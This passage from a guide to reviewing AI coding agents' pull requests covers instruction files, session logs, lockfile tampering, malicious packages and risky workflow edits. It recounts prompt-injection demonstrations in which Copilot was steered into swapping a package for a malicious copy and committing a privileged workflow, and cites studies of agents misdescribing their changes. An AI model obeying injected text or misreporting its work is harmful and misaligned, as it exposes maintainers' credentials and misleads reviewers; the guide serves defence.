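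Agents give instruction files a lot of weight. Xu and Wu (2026), in *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, built 40 small Python projects in which the instruction file required one coding convention while all the existing code used another. They asked Claude Code and Codex to add a feature to each. Without further guidance, 90.1% of the agents' choices followed the file. Claude Code pointed out the contradiction in 79 of its 80 runs but usually followed the file anyway. A single line in the file can therefore outweigh a convention used throughout the code. The conventions were harmless, such as whether to print messages or log them, so the experiment doesn't show that agents would obey a malicious instruction equally often.

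The same experiment suggests that some very wide diffs may be the innocent result of an agent following outdated instructions. In 20 of its 80 runs without the extra guidance, Codex rewrote existing modules to match the outdated file, removing a median of 198 lines from nine files. The project's original tests then failed in 17 of those runs. When an agent has changed many files in the same superficial way, the reviewer should check whether it was following an old instruction.

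According to GitHub, a repository can contain several `AGENTS.md` files, and Copilot gives precedence to the one nearest the code it is working on. A new file in a subfolder can therefore change how Copilot treats that folder, even if the main file is unchanged. Many projects also have one instruction file that points to another. *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (Zarzycki, 2026) examined 22,854 popular GitHub repositories and found 2,388 with both `AGENTS.md` and `CLAUDE.md` at the top level. In 1,540 of them, `CLAUDE.md` simply pointed to `AGENTS.md`, so an edit to `AGENTS.md` would also affect agents that read `CLAUDE.md`.

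These files can also influence automated review. GitHub (2026) announced in June that Copilot's code review now reads the `AGENTS.md` at the top of the repository. It uses the copy on the branch that the pull request would merge into, so a pull request can't rewrite the instructions for its own review. An edit to the file can still affect the review of every later pull request once it is merged. GitHub's more specific instruction files also accept an `excludeAgent` setting that hides them from either the coding agent or Copilot's code review. A reviewer who sees this setting change should ask why one of them should stop receiving those rules.

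Most edits to instruction files are probably routine. Zarzycki found that projects had changed 81.8% of their instruction sets after creating them, and that 24.5% of the commits changing the files carried a marker left by an AI tool. The true share of AI-assisted edits is probably higher, since many tools leave no marker. Some development tools also write to the files. The development server of Next.js, a web framework, inserts a warning that the Next.js programming interface may differ from what the model learned in training. An agent that starts this server to test its work could unintentionally include an edited instruction file in its pull request.

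Reviewers therefore learn more from what changed in an instruction file than from the fact that it was edited. A corrected build command is easy to verify. OWASP advises looking for instructions that weaken security controls or tell the agent to ignore certain kinds of file, and it recommends reviewing these files as strictly as CI configuration. It means little if an instruction has no stated reason, because 74.0% of those in Zarzycki's sample had none. In the date-parsing example, an edit to an instruction file would be another change that the task doesn't explain, and the team should resolve it before merging even if it can't harm the CI run.

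### Tracing an unexplained change

If the diff contains a change that the task doesn't explain, the reviewer can try to find out where it came from, starting with the pull request's description. A change missing from the description is only a modest warning sign. In *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026) compared descriptions with code in 23,247 pull requests from five agents and classed 1.7% as clear mismatches. The share was 8.7% for Copilot and 0.4% for Devin. They also sorted 432 partly or wholly mismatched descriptions by hand. The main fault in 22.0% of these was the omission of significant changes. More often, it was the inclusion of changes that the agent had never made.

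The automatic score behind the 1.7% found only 55% of the clear mismatches in a hand-checked sample, and about a quarter of its alarms were false. *How AI Coding Agents Modify Code* also found that agents' descriptions generally agree with their diffs. That finding and the 1.7% suggest that the missing Dockerfile change in the example is unusual enough to investigate, but careless summaries happen without manipulation.

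Running `git log -- <file>` on the pull request's branch lists the commits that changed the file and shows whether Copilot or a person made each change, and when. If a change came after a request in the pull request's comments, the reviewer should compare it with that request instead of the original issue. However, an agent may bundle several changes into one commit, and it writes the commit message itself. On a developer's laptop, an agent can also rewrite its commits before anyone else sees them.

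**The session log.** Copilot's commit messages link to the session log on a line labelled `Agent-Logs-Url`. GitHub's *Trace any Copilot coding agent commit to its session logs* (2026) describes the link as a way to find out why the agent made a change. According to GitHub's *Managing agent sessions*, the log shows the agent's reasoning and the tools it used, and anyone with access to the repository can read it. People can archive a cloud session but can't delete it. Running `gh agent-task view` with the pull request's number and `--log` prints the same log.

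The reviewer should find where the agent edited the Dockerfile in the log and read what came just before. A failed test followed by an attempt to repair the image would suggest ordinary troubleshooting. An edit made right after the agent read an outside document, with no error in between, is harder to explain. The log may also contain further instructions, since people can send them to Copilot while it works.

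The agent's stated reasoning is weaker evidence than the record of its actions, because a manipulated agent may leave the change out of its reasoning as well as its summary. The record of actions can also be hard to interpret. If an agent runs a script that edits several files, the log may show only the command that started it. Sessions on a developer's own machine are a bigger problem. They are private by default and their owner can delete them, so a reviewer may have no log at all.

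Copilot Chat can now read a session's log and answer questions about it. According to GitHub's *Copilot Chat now sees your agent sessions* (2026), people can ask, for example, what changed, what the agent validated and why. This is convenient for a long log, but the answer is a model's summary, and the log may contain the text that misled the first agent. For a change that could expose credentials, it is better to use the answer to find the right part of the log and then read that part directly.

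GitHub's formatted issue page can omit text that is in the source, such as HTML comments. `gh issue view` with `--json title,body,comments` prints the unformatted text. GitHub removes HTML comments before passing an issue to Copilot, so an instruction in one is unlikely to explain what Copilot did, but it might explain the behaviour of another company's agent that read the issue without such a filter. Finding no injected instructions in the issue doesn't rule out prompt injection, because the agent also reads other things.

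**The edit history.** Copilot received the issue as it stood when the maintainer assigned it, and someone may have changed the text since. GitHub's *Tracking changes in a comment* explains that anyone who can read the repository can click "edited" above a comment to see its earlier versions. The reviewer should compare the times of the edits with the time of the assignment. A comment's author, or anyone with write access, can delete an earlier version from the history. GitHub's *Viewing a comment's edit history details* notes that this removes the content but leaves the editor's name and the time of the edit visible. People have good reasons to delete a version, such as having pasted a password by mistake, but a deletion shortly after the assignment leaves the reviewer unable to check what the agent read.

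In the example, suppose the issue and its history don't mention containers. The session log shows that the agent opened the project's documentation page `docs/importing.md` and edited the Dockerfile immediately afterwards. The page's Git history shows that, two weeks earlier, an outside contributor added a paragraph saying that spreadsheet imports need the setup script. The contributor may have written an honest note for human readers or an instruction meant for agents, and it may be impossible to tell which from the wording alone. But the reviewer now knows where the Dockerfile line probably came from, and can ask the maintainer who merged the paragraph whether anyone checked the script.

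## Checking dependency and lockfile changes

When the reviewer expands `package-lock.json` in the day-first pull request, only one entry turns out to be different. It belongs to an HTTP library, which the application uses to call other web services and which the issue never mentions. (The library and the outside address are fictional.)

```diff
 "node_modules/example-http": {
-  "version": "2.4.1",
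-  "resolved": "https://registry.npmjs.org/example-http/-/example-http-2.4.1.tgz",
-  "integrity": "sha512-Qm7v..."
+  "version": "2.4.2",
+  "resolved": "https://packages.example.net/example-http-2.4.2.tgz",
+  "integrity": "sha512-x9Tc..."
 }
```

npm's *package-lock.json* defines `resolved` as the place the package came from and `integrity` as a checksum, a string that npm calculates from the file's contents. The new `resolved` address isn't on npm's public registry, the server that most JavaScript projects get their packages from. Someone skimming the diff might still take the change for routine maintenance, because the version only goes from 2.4.1 to 2.4.2, and a patch update like this normally contains only small fixes.

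### How a version number leads to running code

The manifest normally gives a range of versions for each package. Here the range is `^2.4.0`, which allows 2.4.0 and any later release below 3.0.0. When an agent adds or updates a package, npm chooses a version within the range, does the same for everything that package depends on, and records the choices in the lockfile. Programmers call this step resolution.

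A CI run usually skips resolution and installs what the lockfile lists, often with `npm ci`. According to npm, this command stops with an error if the manifest and lockfile don't match, and it never changes either file. In the example they match, because 2.4.2 is within the range. The command then downloads each package from the recorded address, checks it against the recorded checksum and unpacks it.

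None of this executes the package. The danger to CI starts at the next step, when npm may run the package's install scripts. If there are none, or npm blocks them, the package's code runs once the application or a test imports it. The date parser's test has no use for an HTTP library, but other tests in the same run probably import it. Either way, the code can reach any credentials available to that step of the job. In the example, the install step has the token for private packages. (Python packages that come as source code can run build scripts even earlier, while the package manager is still working out what they depend on.)

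npm's default protections depend on its version. GitHub's *npm install-time security and GAT bypass2fa deprecation* (2026) announced in July that npm 12 no longer runs dependencies' install scripts unless the project allows them. By default it also refuses packages from Git repositories and remote addresses. Files on the same host as the project's registry still install normally, but the library in the example is on another host, so npm 12 should reject it. However, Node.js, the program that runs JavaScript outside a browser, comes with its own copy of npm, which may be older, so the reviewer needs to find out which version CI uses, perhaps from the log of an earlier run. A line in `.npmrc` can also switch these protections off.

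### Comparing the lockfile with the task and the manifest

The reviewer should start by asking whether the task needs the package. Fixing the day-first bug doesn't require a new or updated HTTP library. New features are harder to judge, because an agent may add a library where a few lines of code would do. Before the run, the reviewer only needs to decide whether the package is a plausible way to do the task. Asking this first lets the agent remove an unnecessary package before anyone spends time checking it.

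The reviewer next checks whether the manifest accounts for every changed entry in the lockfile. One new line in the manifest can change hundreds of entries. The command `npm ls <package> --package-lock-only` reads the lockfile without installing anything and prints the chain of packages that leads to the named package. If no chain leads back to the manifest, or an existing entry has changed for no visible reason, the reviewer should find out why.

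Lockfile changes can have innocent explanations. The agent may have run `npm update`, which moves packages to newer versions within their ranges, or a command that replaces vulnerable versions. Newer versions of npm also convert lockfiles from npm 6 or earlier, which can rewrite much of the file but should not change package versions. In the example, `npm update` could explain the new version but wouldn't normally change the host.

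### Package names, including invented ones

A package added by the pull request should have the right name and a long history under that name. Attackers publish packages whose names differ from a popular package's by a letter or an extra word, which is easy to miss in a long lockfile. The reviewer can check the name against the library's own documentation, reached independently of the pull request. OWASP recommends checking the package's creation date, download count and maintainers, and being suspicious of packages less than 30 days old.

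A high download count is weak evidence that a package is safe. The Hacker News' *Malicious npm Package indexed-btree Hid Its Loader in Runtime Code Before Removal* (2026) describes a malicious package that had millions of downloads.

Slopsquatting is an attack in which someone registers a package name that a language model has invented. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (Churilov, 2026) analyzes almost 200,000 answers that five models gave to programming questions. Depending on the model, 3.6% to 5.0% of the package references were to packages that didn't exist at the time. 104 of the invented names came from all five models, so one malicious package could reach users of several companies' models.

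Attackers don't seem to be registering these names in large numbers. Churilov found that people had registered about 1% of the invented names within six months. One of those registrations contained malware. The models also suggested at least 23 names that had hosted malware in the past. The models date from October 2025 to March 2026, so newer models may have different rates.

The study examined written answers, whereas a coding agent usually tries to install the package and gets an error if it doesn't exist. If the lockfile has a genuine registry entry for an unfamiliar package, somebody has registered that name, and the reviewer needs to find out who. Raj and Sahu (2026), in *Names Can Hurt*, tested locally run coding models and found that half of the invented names their system flagged already existed on PyPI, the Python registry, as low-quality lookalikes of well-known projects. A package's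 existence is therefore weak evidence that it is the right one. An agent may also add a name to a Python requirements file without installing the package, and an attacker could then register that name before CI runs.

### Download addresses

Every download address in the lockfile should point to a registry the project normally uses. For an npm project, `gh pr diff <number> | grep '"resolved"'` prints the addresses in the diff. The reviewer should read the full host name, because `registry.npmjs.org.example.net` belongs to whoever owns `example.net`. The rest of the address should contain the expected package name, since the right registry can still host the wrong package.

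In August 2025, the security company Trail of Bits demonstrated how a prompt injection could make a coding agent tamper with a lockfile. The company's *Prompt injection engineering for attackers* describes a small Python web application built as the target, and an issue that asked for Spanish and French support but also contained a prompt injection. When a maintainer assigned the issue to Copilot, the agent opened a pull request that added a translation library, as the task required. The pull request also changed the lockfile, `uv.lock`, so that a legitimate package would be replaced by a malicious copy downloaded from an outside address. That copy would let an attacker run commands on the server once the application was live.

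The address was visible in the diff, but nothing else about the pull request looked strange. Translation support plausibly needs a new package, and adding one changes the lockfile, so a reviewer who only compared the file names with the task would have found nothing wrong. Trail of Bits put the change in the lockfile because programmers rarely review lockfiles, let alone read each address in them. The company didn't measure how many reviewers would have missed it, but its reasoning is plausible because lockfiles are long and GitHub collapses them, although npm says its lockfile format is partly meant to make diffs readable.

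The demonstration targeted the application after a merge. A CI run on the same pull request would probably also have installed the malicious copy and executed its code when a test imported it.

Some unusual addresses are harmless, because a company may use a private registry or a mirror of public packages. However, npm reads `registry.npmjs.org` in a lockfile as whichever registry the machine uses, so a mirror doesn't normally require different addresses in the file. If nine hundred packages come from one host and a single package comes from another, the reviewer should ask why that package uses a different host.

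### Checksums

If a checksum changes but the version doesn't, the lockfile may now expect a different file under the same version number. This should almost never happen on npm's public registry, because nobody can replace a version after publishing it. The usual harmless cause is a switch from SHA-1 to SHA-512, which is visible at the start of the checksum. A private registry that repackages its downloads could also cause it. Python releases can contain several files, and a project may add more later, so an added checksum is less suspicious than an altered one.

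During installation, npm compares the downloaded file with the checksum in the lockfile. This protects against changes to the file after the lockfile is written, but not against an attacker who has influenced the lockfile itself. In the example, the address and checksum changed together, so the file at the new address would probably pass npm's comparison. The reviewer needs the checksum from the registry instead.

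### Rebuilding the lockfile

The reviewer can rebuild the lockfile to check whether the manifest explains the change. The rebuild should run on a temporary virtual machine or in a container without credentials, because the manifest comes from the agent's branch. GitHub's *Upcoming breaking changes for npm v12* (2026) notes that, before the new defaults, a dependency from a Git repository could execute code even with install scripts turned off.

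The reviewer copies the main branch's lockfile and the pull request's manifest into an empty folder, leaves out the branch's `.npmrc`, and runs:

```text
npm install --package-lock-only --ignore-scripts
```

This updates the lockfile to match the manifest without installing the packages. Starting with the main branch's lockfile is important because, without a lockfile, npm would choose new versions for many packages, making the relevant difference hard to find.

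In the example, the rebuilt lockfile is the same as the one on the main branch, because version 2.4.1 still satisfies the manifest. Nothing in the pull request required an update. The agent may have upgraded the library anyway, so the reviewer asks the registry about the new version:

```text
npm view example-http@2.4.2 dist.tarball dist.integrity
```

| | Pull request | Rebuilt lockfile | Registry's version 2.4.2 |
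|---|---|---|---|
| Version | 2.4.2 | 2.4.1 | 2.4.2 |
| Host | `packages.example.net` | `registry.npmjs.org` | `registry.npmjs.org` |
| Checksum begins | `x9Tc` | `Qm7v` | `b3Lk` |

The library does have a version 2.4.2, but the official release's checksum doesn't match the one in the pull request, so CI would download a different file under the library's name. An ordinary update from the public registry wouldn't cause this mismatch, and the reviewer can detect it without opening the unknown file. If the checksums had matched, the file would have been identical to the official release, and a mirror would have been a likely explanation for the address.

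If npm has to look up private packages, the rebuild may fail without the registry token. The reviewer shouldn't add the token just to complete the rebuild, and can still use `npm view` for public packages.

### Release age and the axios compromise

A package can pass all the checks so far and still be malicious if an attacker has taken over the account that publishes it. On 31 March 2026, an attacker used a maintainer's account to publish two malicious versions of axios, an HTTP library with more than 100 million downloads a week (Tafani-Dereeper, 2026). Both versions, 1.14.1 and 0.30.4, added a dependency called `plain-crypto-js`, whose name imitates the popular `crypto-js`. When installed, the dependency downloaded and ran a program that gave the attacker remote control of the machine.

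*Axios Supply-Chain Attack* (Solar Designer, 2026) reproduces the maintainer's timeline of the incident. Version 1.14.1 appeared at 00:21 UTC and 0.30.4 at around 01:00, and npm removed both at 03:15, so the first was available for just under three hours. During that time, a routine update could install the malicious version in a project whose manifest asked for `^1.14.0`. People who noticed the compromise opened issues to warn others, but the attacker used the compromised account to delete them, so an empty issue list is poor evidence that a release published an hour ago is safe.

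In an agent's pull request, the compromised axios release would have looked like a patch update to a well-known library, from the right registry and with a valid checksum. The reviewer could have noticed that the release was only hours old and that a small update had added an unfamiliar package. SafeDep's *axios Compromised* compared the manifests and found only two changes, the addition of `plain-crypto-js` and the removal of a development script. The added package had first been published less than 24 hours earlier. The lockfile doesn't give release dates, but `npm view <package> time` lists when each version was published.

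Although the attack was brief, the security company StepSecurity detected unusual contact with the attacker's server in more than 12,000 projects, according to Tenable's *Frequently Asked Questions About the Axios npm Supply Chain Attack*. SANS, a security training organisation, notes that projects were safe if their lockfile held axios at an earlier version or their CI suppressed install scripts. But an agent that updates the lockfile can remove the first protection by replacing the safe version with the new one.

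If CI has already installed a suspicious release, the installed files may not show what happened. *When Trust Becomes a Weapon*, from the United Nations University, warns that the malicious axios dependency left a clean manifest behind after it ran. It recommends checking the CI logs to find out which runs installed the affected versions, and replacing all secrets those runs could access.

Some packages also come with provenance, a signed record of the source code and build system that produced a release. Provenance can reveal a release published from an unexpected place, but it can't show that the build system was safe. Socket's *OpenAPI React Query Codegen Compromised in Mini Shai-Hulud npm Supply Chain Attack* (2026) reports that attackers published ten malicious versions of a code-generation tool in August 2026, all with valid provenance.

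### Waiting before using a new release

People often discover malicious releases quickly, so a project can avoid many of them by waiting a few days before installing a new release. Since July 2026, Dependabot has waited at least three days after a release before proposing a routine update. GitHub's *The case for a cooldown* bases this delay partly on a review of 21 widely reported incidents between 2018 and 2026, and concludes that a waiting period could have filtered out most of the short-lived malicious releases. The Axios compromise fits this pattern, as do the malicious versions of chalk, debug and other packages that were live for about two hours in September 2025.

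Others favour a longer wait. *package managers need to cool down* (2026) describes an analysis by William Woodruff, which found that eight of ten attacks had a window of opportunity of less than a week. A seven-day wait would have covered them. Three days should be enough for attacks like the one on axios, but neither analysis is much evidence about attacks that nobody has discovered. GitHub acknowledges that waiting does little against a backdoor that stays dormant, sabotage by a maintainer or a compromised build system.

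Dependabot's wait doesn't apply to other coding agents. An agent that installs the latest version of a package may get one that is ten minutes old, unless the package manager enforces a delay. According to blog.stephane-robert.info, pnpm has imposed a 24-hour wait by default since April 2026, while npm has offered a similar setting, `min-release-age`, since February but leaves it off by default. The npm setting affects which version npm chooses, so it may not stop `npm ci` from installing a new release already in the lockfile. The reviewer should still check the release date.

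If GitHub is holding the CI run, the reviewer can also wait a few days and check the release again before approving the run. This helps with a release on the public registry, where researchers and scanners look for malware. It doesn't help with the library in the example, because there is no reason to think anyone is examining the file on the outside server.

The main objection to waiting is that it also delays security fixes. ReversingLabs quotes Vishal Agarwal, Averlo's technology chief, as saying that patching fast and pinning tightly are "in structural conflict". Sonatype's *Software Dependency Cooldowns Are a Symptom, Not a Strategy* argues that a waiting period can't distinguish a maintainer's urgent fix from an attacker's release. Sonatype sells software supply chain products, but the point is correct because a timer only measures a release's age. Three days can be too long when attackers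 are already exploiting a flaw.

Package tools handle this by making exceptions. GitHub says that Dependabot's security updates still open immediately. npm has added a way to exclude chosen packages from the wait, and a warning when the wait blocks a security fix. These exceptions resolve much of the objection, as long as someone confirms that the update is a security fix. An agent may describe an update as urgent, but the reviewer should look for a published security advisory that names the package and the corrected version. The day-first pull request has no advisory and no reason to hurry, so a delay would do little harm.

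### Install scripts

A package that gains an install script is worth checking, because the script can run before any test starts. npm's lockfile marks packages that have one with `hasInstallScript`. A new mark on an existing package is easy to spot, but a missing mark doesn't prove the package has no script, since an agent can edit the lockfile. For a release on the registry, `npm view <package>@<version> scripts` shows the scripts in the published manifest without installing the package.

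New install scripts are a particularly useful warning sign in updates to established packages. EconoTimes' *Compromised npm packages account for most exposure in study* reports on a Databricks analysis of roughly 5,400 malicious npm packages published between December 2025 and October 2026. Attackers added or changed install scripts in 78% of the compromised versions of legitimate packages, but in only 4% of the packages they created themselves. The absence of a new script is therefore weak evidence that an unfamiliar package is safe. Compromised legitimate packages made up 7% of the total but more than 99% of the recorded download exposure, so a reviewer shouldn't skip an update just because the library is well known.

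SC Media's *Jscrambler npm package version 8.14.0 contained a malicious infostealer* (2026) describes one such case from July 2026. A script in the package ran before installation finished and collected cloud credentials and the configuration files of AI coding tools, among other data. npm 12's default settings should have blocked the script, because they don't let dependencies' install scripts run without permission.

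npm 12 keeps permission to run install scripts in the manifest's `allowScripts` field. If an agent adds a package there, that package's install scripts can run in CI again. This may be legitimate, because some packages use install scripts to compile parts written in another language. The reviewer should check that the package needs the script and that the permission covers only that package. The `dangerously-allow-all-scripts` setting removes the restriction for every dependency, and there is no reason to use it for a date fix.

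Blocking install scripts does not stop all malicious package code. The malicious package that The Hacker News described did not use install scripts; its code ran when an application imported the package. If tests in the CI run import such a package, its code will run even with every install script turned off.

### Downgrades and known vulnerabilities

The last check is whether the agent has chosen an older version of a package or one with a known vulnerability. OWASP warns that language models often suggest versions that were current during training but have since turned out to be vulnerable. An automated scan can find many of these. For npm, `npm audit --package-lock-only` checks the lockfile against known vulnerabilities without installing the packages.

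This check comes last because an ordinary vulnerability rarely endangers the CI runner. It is usually a mistake that someone has to exploit, for example by sending a crafted request to the finished application, so it is mainly a reason to refuse the merge. A waiting period doesn't help because, as Datadog points out, these flaws are in versions that have been public long enough to pass any delay.

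A known malicious version is much more urgent, since it can attack the runner directly. Registries normally remove such versions, but a company's mirror may still have a copy. The GitHub Advisory Database lists malicious packages as well as ordinary vulnerabilities, so the reviewer can search it for the package and version before approving the run. GitHub says it published more than 6,500 npm malware advisories in the year ending May 2026.

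Downgrades are easy to spot when the lockfile diff replaces a version number with a lower one. The reviewer should also look for a new `overrides` entry in the manifest, which can force an older version of an indirect dependency. A downgrade can be the correct response, as it was after the axios compromise, when affected projects needed to return to version 1.14.0 or 0.30.3. But the pull request should give a reason like this, and the reviewer should be able to confirm it in the library's own advisory or release notes.

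## Checking changes to workflow files

The day-first pull request also changes the workflow file `.github/workflows/test.yml`. The main branch has this version, with a shortened commit identifier:

```yaml
name: Test
on:
  pull_request:
permissions:
  contents: read
jobs:
  test:
    runs-on: ubuntu-latest
    steps:
      - uses: actions/checkout@8f3c2d1 # v7
      - run: docker build .
      - run: npm ci
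        env:
          NPM_TOKEN: ${{ secrets.NPM_TOKEN }}
      - run: npm test
```

The `on` entry names the trigger, the event that starts the workflow, which here is someone opening or updating a pull request. The `permissions` entry lets the job token read the repository's contents and do almost nothing else. `runs-on` chooses the runner, and `ubuntu-latest` means a new virtual machine from GitHub. A `uses` step runs an action, and GitHub's own `actions/checkout` copies the project onto the runner. A `run` step executes shell commands on that machine. The `npm ci` step also loads a secret, the token for private packages.

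A reviewer should open the whole file as well as the diff, because an entry near the top can affect a step fifty lines below. For example, if an agent moves the `env` block containing a token from the `npm ci` step to the top of the file, every step can read the token, even though the diff looks like tidying.

### Which copy of the file GitHub uses

A workflow's trigger determines whether edits to the workflow take effect in the run waiting for approval or only after someone merges them. The table is based on GitHub's *Events that trigger workflows*.

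| Trigger | What starts the workflow | Copy of the file that GitHub uses | When an agent's edit takes effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| `push` | A push to a branch | The one on that branch | In the waiting run |
| `pull_request` | Someone opens or updates a pull request | The one in a trial merge of the branch into its target | In the waiting run |
| `pull_request_target` | The same events | The one on the default branch | After the merge |
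| `issues`, `issue_comment` | Someone opens an issue or writes a comment | The one on the default branch | After the merge |
| `workflow_run` | Another workflow starts or finishes | The one on the default branch | After the merge |
| `schedule` | A set time | The one on the default branch | After the merge |
| `release` | Someone publishes a release | The one in the released version | When a release includes it |

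The first two rows matter most before a run. A new workflow file with a `push` trigger can run on the agent's branch before anyone merges it, so an agent can change what CI does without editing an existing workflow. An agent could also add `pull_request` to the triggers of a workflow that publishes releases. Approving the run would then start the release job on unreviewed code, with whatever secrets that job normally loads.

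Edits to the other workflows can't harm the waiting run, but they may expose the project to strangers after the merge. Someone other than the person who approves the run may merge the pull request, so it is worth commenting on the line straight away.

The trigger also affects which checks appear. GitHub doesn't start `pull_request` workflows while the branch has a merge conflict, but it does start `pull_request_target` workflows. If an agent's pull request shows no test results, the cause may therefore be a merge conflict rather than a run waiting for approval.

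Since 8 December 2025, `pull_request_target` has taken both the workflow file and the code it checks out by default from the repository's default branch, according to GitHub's *Actions pull_request_target and environment branch protections changes* (2025). Before that, the workflow came from the pull request's target branch. Even after a maintainer fixed a vulnerable workflow on the main branch, an attacker could still use the old copy by targeting a forgotten branch that contained it.

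The same update affected environments, which are named deployment targets such as `production`. They have their own secrets and rules about which branches may use them. For pull requests, GitHub now applies those rules to the trial merge instead of the agent's branch. This stopped some existing rules from matching, and GitHub suggested adding a pattern for trial merges or, as a last resort, turning the rules off. In a project that did either, a new `environment: production` line in a test workflow could give a pull request's code the production secrets.

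### The workflow that Copilot committed for an outsider

Before that change, Adnan Khan found a way to make Copilot's own branch the source of a privileged workflow. Khan's May 2025 demonstration began with an issue requesting a short document about considerate software development. Copilot also committed a new workflow called "Lint Pull Requests".

Even a reviewer who knew nothing about the injection could have seen several problems in that file. The workflow was triggered by `pull_request_target`, checked out code from whoever opened a later pull request, and ran an unfamiliar account's action, identified only by the tag `v1`. It converted all the project's secrets into text to get one token for the action, although a workflow can name the secret it needs. The linter was also unnecessary for a document about software development.

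GitHub held only the runs that Copilot triggered for approval, so Khan could start this one by using a second account to open a pull request from a fork, targeting Copilot's branch. Fork runs with this trigger don't need approval either. The workflow started immediately, so it could run before a careful maintainer had finished reading the diff. It had access to the repository's secrets and a job token with write permission.

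Khan reported the problem on 21 May 2025. GitHub stopped pull requests aimed at Copilot's branches from starting these workflows on 22 or 23 May (Khan's account gives both dates). In July it fixed a related flaw that let someone change an issue after the maintainer read it but before Copilot did. The December change blocked the route for every branch other than the default one. François Proulx of Boost Security independently found the same weakness a few days after Khan.

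These fixes stop an outsider from starting the workflow before a merge, but Khan notes that Copilot will still commit a malicious workflow if someone asks for one. If a maintainer merged the same file today into the default branch of a private repository, or of a public one whose policy allows the trigger, a later pull request could start the workflow.

### Changes that give a run more access

The table lists the changes to look for. The innocent reasons in the last column rest on judgement, not on counts.

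| Change in the diff | What it would allow | Commonest innocent reason |
|---|---|---|
| A privileged trigger, such as `pull_request_target` or `issue_comment` | Outsiders can start a job with secrets or a writable token after the merge | The workflow labels pull requests or answers comments |
| Wider `permissions` | Code in the job can change the repository | A step posts a comment or publishes a report |
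| A newly referenced secret | Code in the job can copy it | A test needs to log in to a service |
| A runner inside the organisation | Code in the job may reach internal systems | The tests need more memory or special hardware |
| An unfamiliar action, or one without a commit identifier | The action's owner, or someone who takes over the account, chooses what runs | The agent copied an example from the documentation |
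| A command that downloads and runs a script | Whoever controls the address chooses what runs | It is the tool's official installation method |
| Outside text inserted into shell code | Anyone who can write that text can run commands | Someone wanted to print it while debugging |
| An AI agent step that reads public comments | Strangers can try to steer an agent that has the job's access | The project wants automatic reviews or sorting of issues |

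**Triggers.** A privileged trigger becomes dangerous when the job also executes an outsider's code. The workflow first fetches the code from the pull request, often by setting `ref` to the pull request's latest commit. A later command, such as `make test`, then runs something from it. Fetching the code doesn't execute it, so a reviewer who finds this step should check whether a later command does.

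Attackers search for this combination automatically. A March warning on Openwall (2026) described hackerbot-claw, a campaign that scanned public repositories for insecure workflows and compromised several well-known projects. In one workflow that StepSecurity reproduces, a `pull_request_target` job fetched the attacker's code and ran a quality-checking script from it.

Since June 2026, version 7 of GitHub's `actions/checkout` has blocked fetching a fork's pull request in `pull_request_target` workflows and in `workflow_run` workflows triggered by a pull request. A project can turn this protection off with the `allow-unsafe-pr-checkout` input, which GitHub (2026) named so that reviewers would notice it. The protection doesn't cover code that a workflow fetches with `git` or `gh` commands, code from an unrelated repository, or workflows that start from comments. It also doesn't apply to branches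 inside the repository, so it has no effect on an ordinary run of Copilot's code.

A write-capable `cache-mode` in a `pull_request_target` workflow is also worth questioning, because it lets the workflow change the default branch's cache. GitHub normally makes that cache read-only for these workflows, since a poisoned cache could affect later jobs.

Some trigger edits currently have a good reason. GitHub postponed its default block on `pull_request_target` in public repositories from 2 November to 2 December 2026. On two days in November, it enforced the block for two hours so that maintainers could see which workflows would fail. Someone may therefore have asked an agent to replace the trigger. That would explain edits that remove `pull_request_target`, but not edits that add it.

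**Permissions.** The reviewer should look for permissions changed from `read` to `write`, a deleted `permissions` entry, which restores the repository's default, and a new entry inside a job, which overrides the one at the top of the file. The reviewer should also look for `id-token: write`, which lets the job request a signed proof of its identity. Cloud providers and package registries can accept this proof in place of a password, so the job may be able to deploy or publish without any stored secret.

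Broad permissions are common in ordinary projects. *GitHub Actions security in Python packages* (2026) scanned the repositories of packages on PyPI and found workflows with excessive permissions in 102,235 of them. The scan covered only the workflow files, so it would have missed any project settings that limit the damage. Only 6 of the 49 GitHub Actions security advisories the paper counted were about excessive permissions. An agent that copies a broad `permissions` entry from a neighbouring workflow is probably following the project's habits, but it needs a reason to widen a narrow one.

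The reviewer can search the diff for `secrets` and compare each secret's name with those in the main branch's version of the workflow. A new secret matters even if the step that loads it looks harmless, because other code on the same runner may be able to read it. `secrets: inherit` needs the same attention because it gives the called workflow every secret available to the calling one.

In one campaign, attackers changed projects' workflows to send stored PyPI tokens to outside servers (PyPI, 2025). They got some of the tokens but don't appear to have used them on PyPI, and PyPI cancelled the affected tokens.

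Newer campaigns have been much larger. SecurityWeek's *Over 5,500 GitHub Repositories Infected in ‘Megalodon’ Supply Chain Attack* reports that on 18 May 2026, attackers pushed more than 5,700 malicious commits to over 5,500 repositories within six hours. The commits added workflows that stole credentials. The Hacker News reports that the attackers forged author names such as `build-bot`. An automated-sounding author name is therefore no reason to trust a workflow edit.

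TechRadar's *Thousands of GitHub repositories targeted in widespread attack* reports that in November 2026, attackers in another campaign used 4,837 compromised accounts to open pull requests in 61,764 repositories. Zorz's *Check your GitHub repos* (2026) reports that the attackers' program ran in more than 1,800 repositories and took CI secrets and cloud credentials. Neither campaign needed a coding agent, but a manipulated agent could produce the same kind of edit.

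**Runners.** A change to `runs-on` can move the job from GitHub's temporary machine to one that the organisation owns. GitHub advises projects to isolate such machines from internal resources and not to reuse them between runs. If the organisation does reuse them, hostile code from one run may still be on the machine during the next. The labels for these machines are often just names, such as `build-large`, so the reviewer may have to ask a colleague what a label refers to.

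### Actions and movable version tags

A `uses` line such as `actions/checkout@v7` gives the action's repository and version. The version here is a tag, a label the owner can move from one commit to another. GitHub looks up the tag each time the workflow runs, so the code can change even if the line doesn't. A full commit identifier has 40 characters and always refers to the same code.

In March 2025, an attacker moved the existing version tags of `tj-actions/changed-files`, a popular action that lists the files a pull request changes, to a malicious commit. The commit copied secrets from the runner's memory into the run's log, which anyone can read if the repository is public. Projects that used the tags ran the malicious code without any change to their own files, so they had no diff to review. Projects that had pinned the action to an earlier commit kept running the earlier code. According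 to Astral, which makes tools for Python programmers, the compromise began with a familiar workflow weakness.

The same thing happened a year later to Trivy, a security scanner. Eclipse Foundation's *Stop trusting mutable references* reports that on 19 March 2026 an attacker with stolen credentials moved 76 of the 77 version tags of Trivy's main action to malicious code. That code ran first and then let the scan continue, so the affected workflows appeared to work normally. An action's good reputation and a successful run are therefore not enough to show that it is safe.

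Malicious tags can also remain after an incident. *Re-Enabled GitHub Actions Expose Thousands of Repositories to Mini Shai-Hulud* (Zanki, 2026) describes two compromised actions that became available again in September 2026 with their malicious tags still in place.

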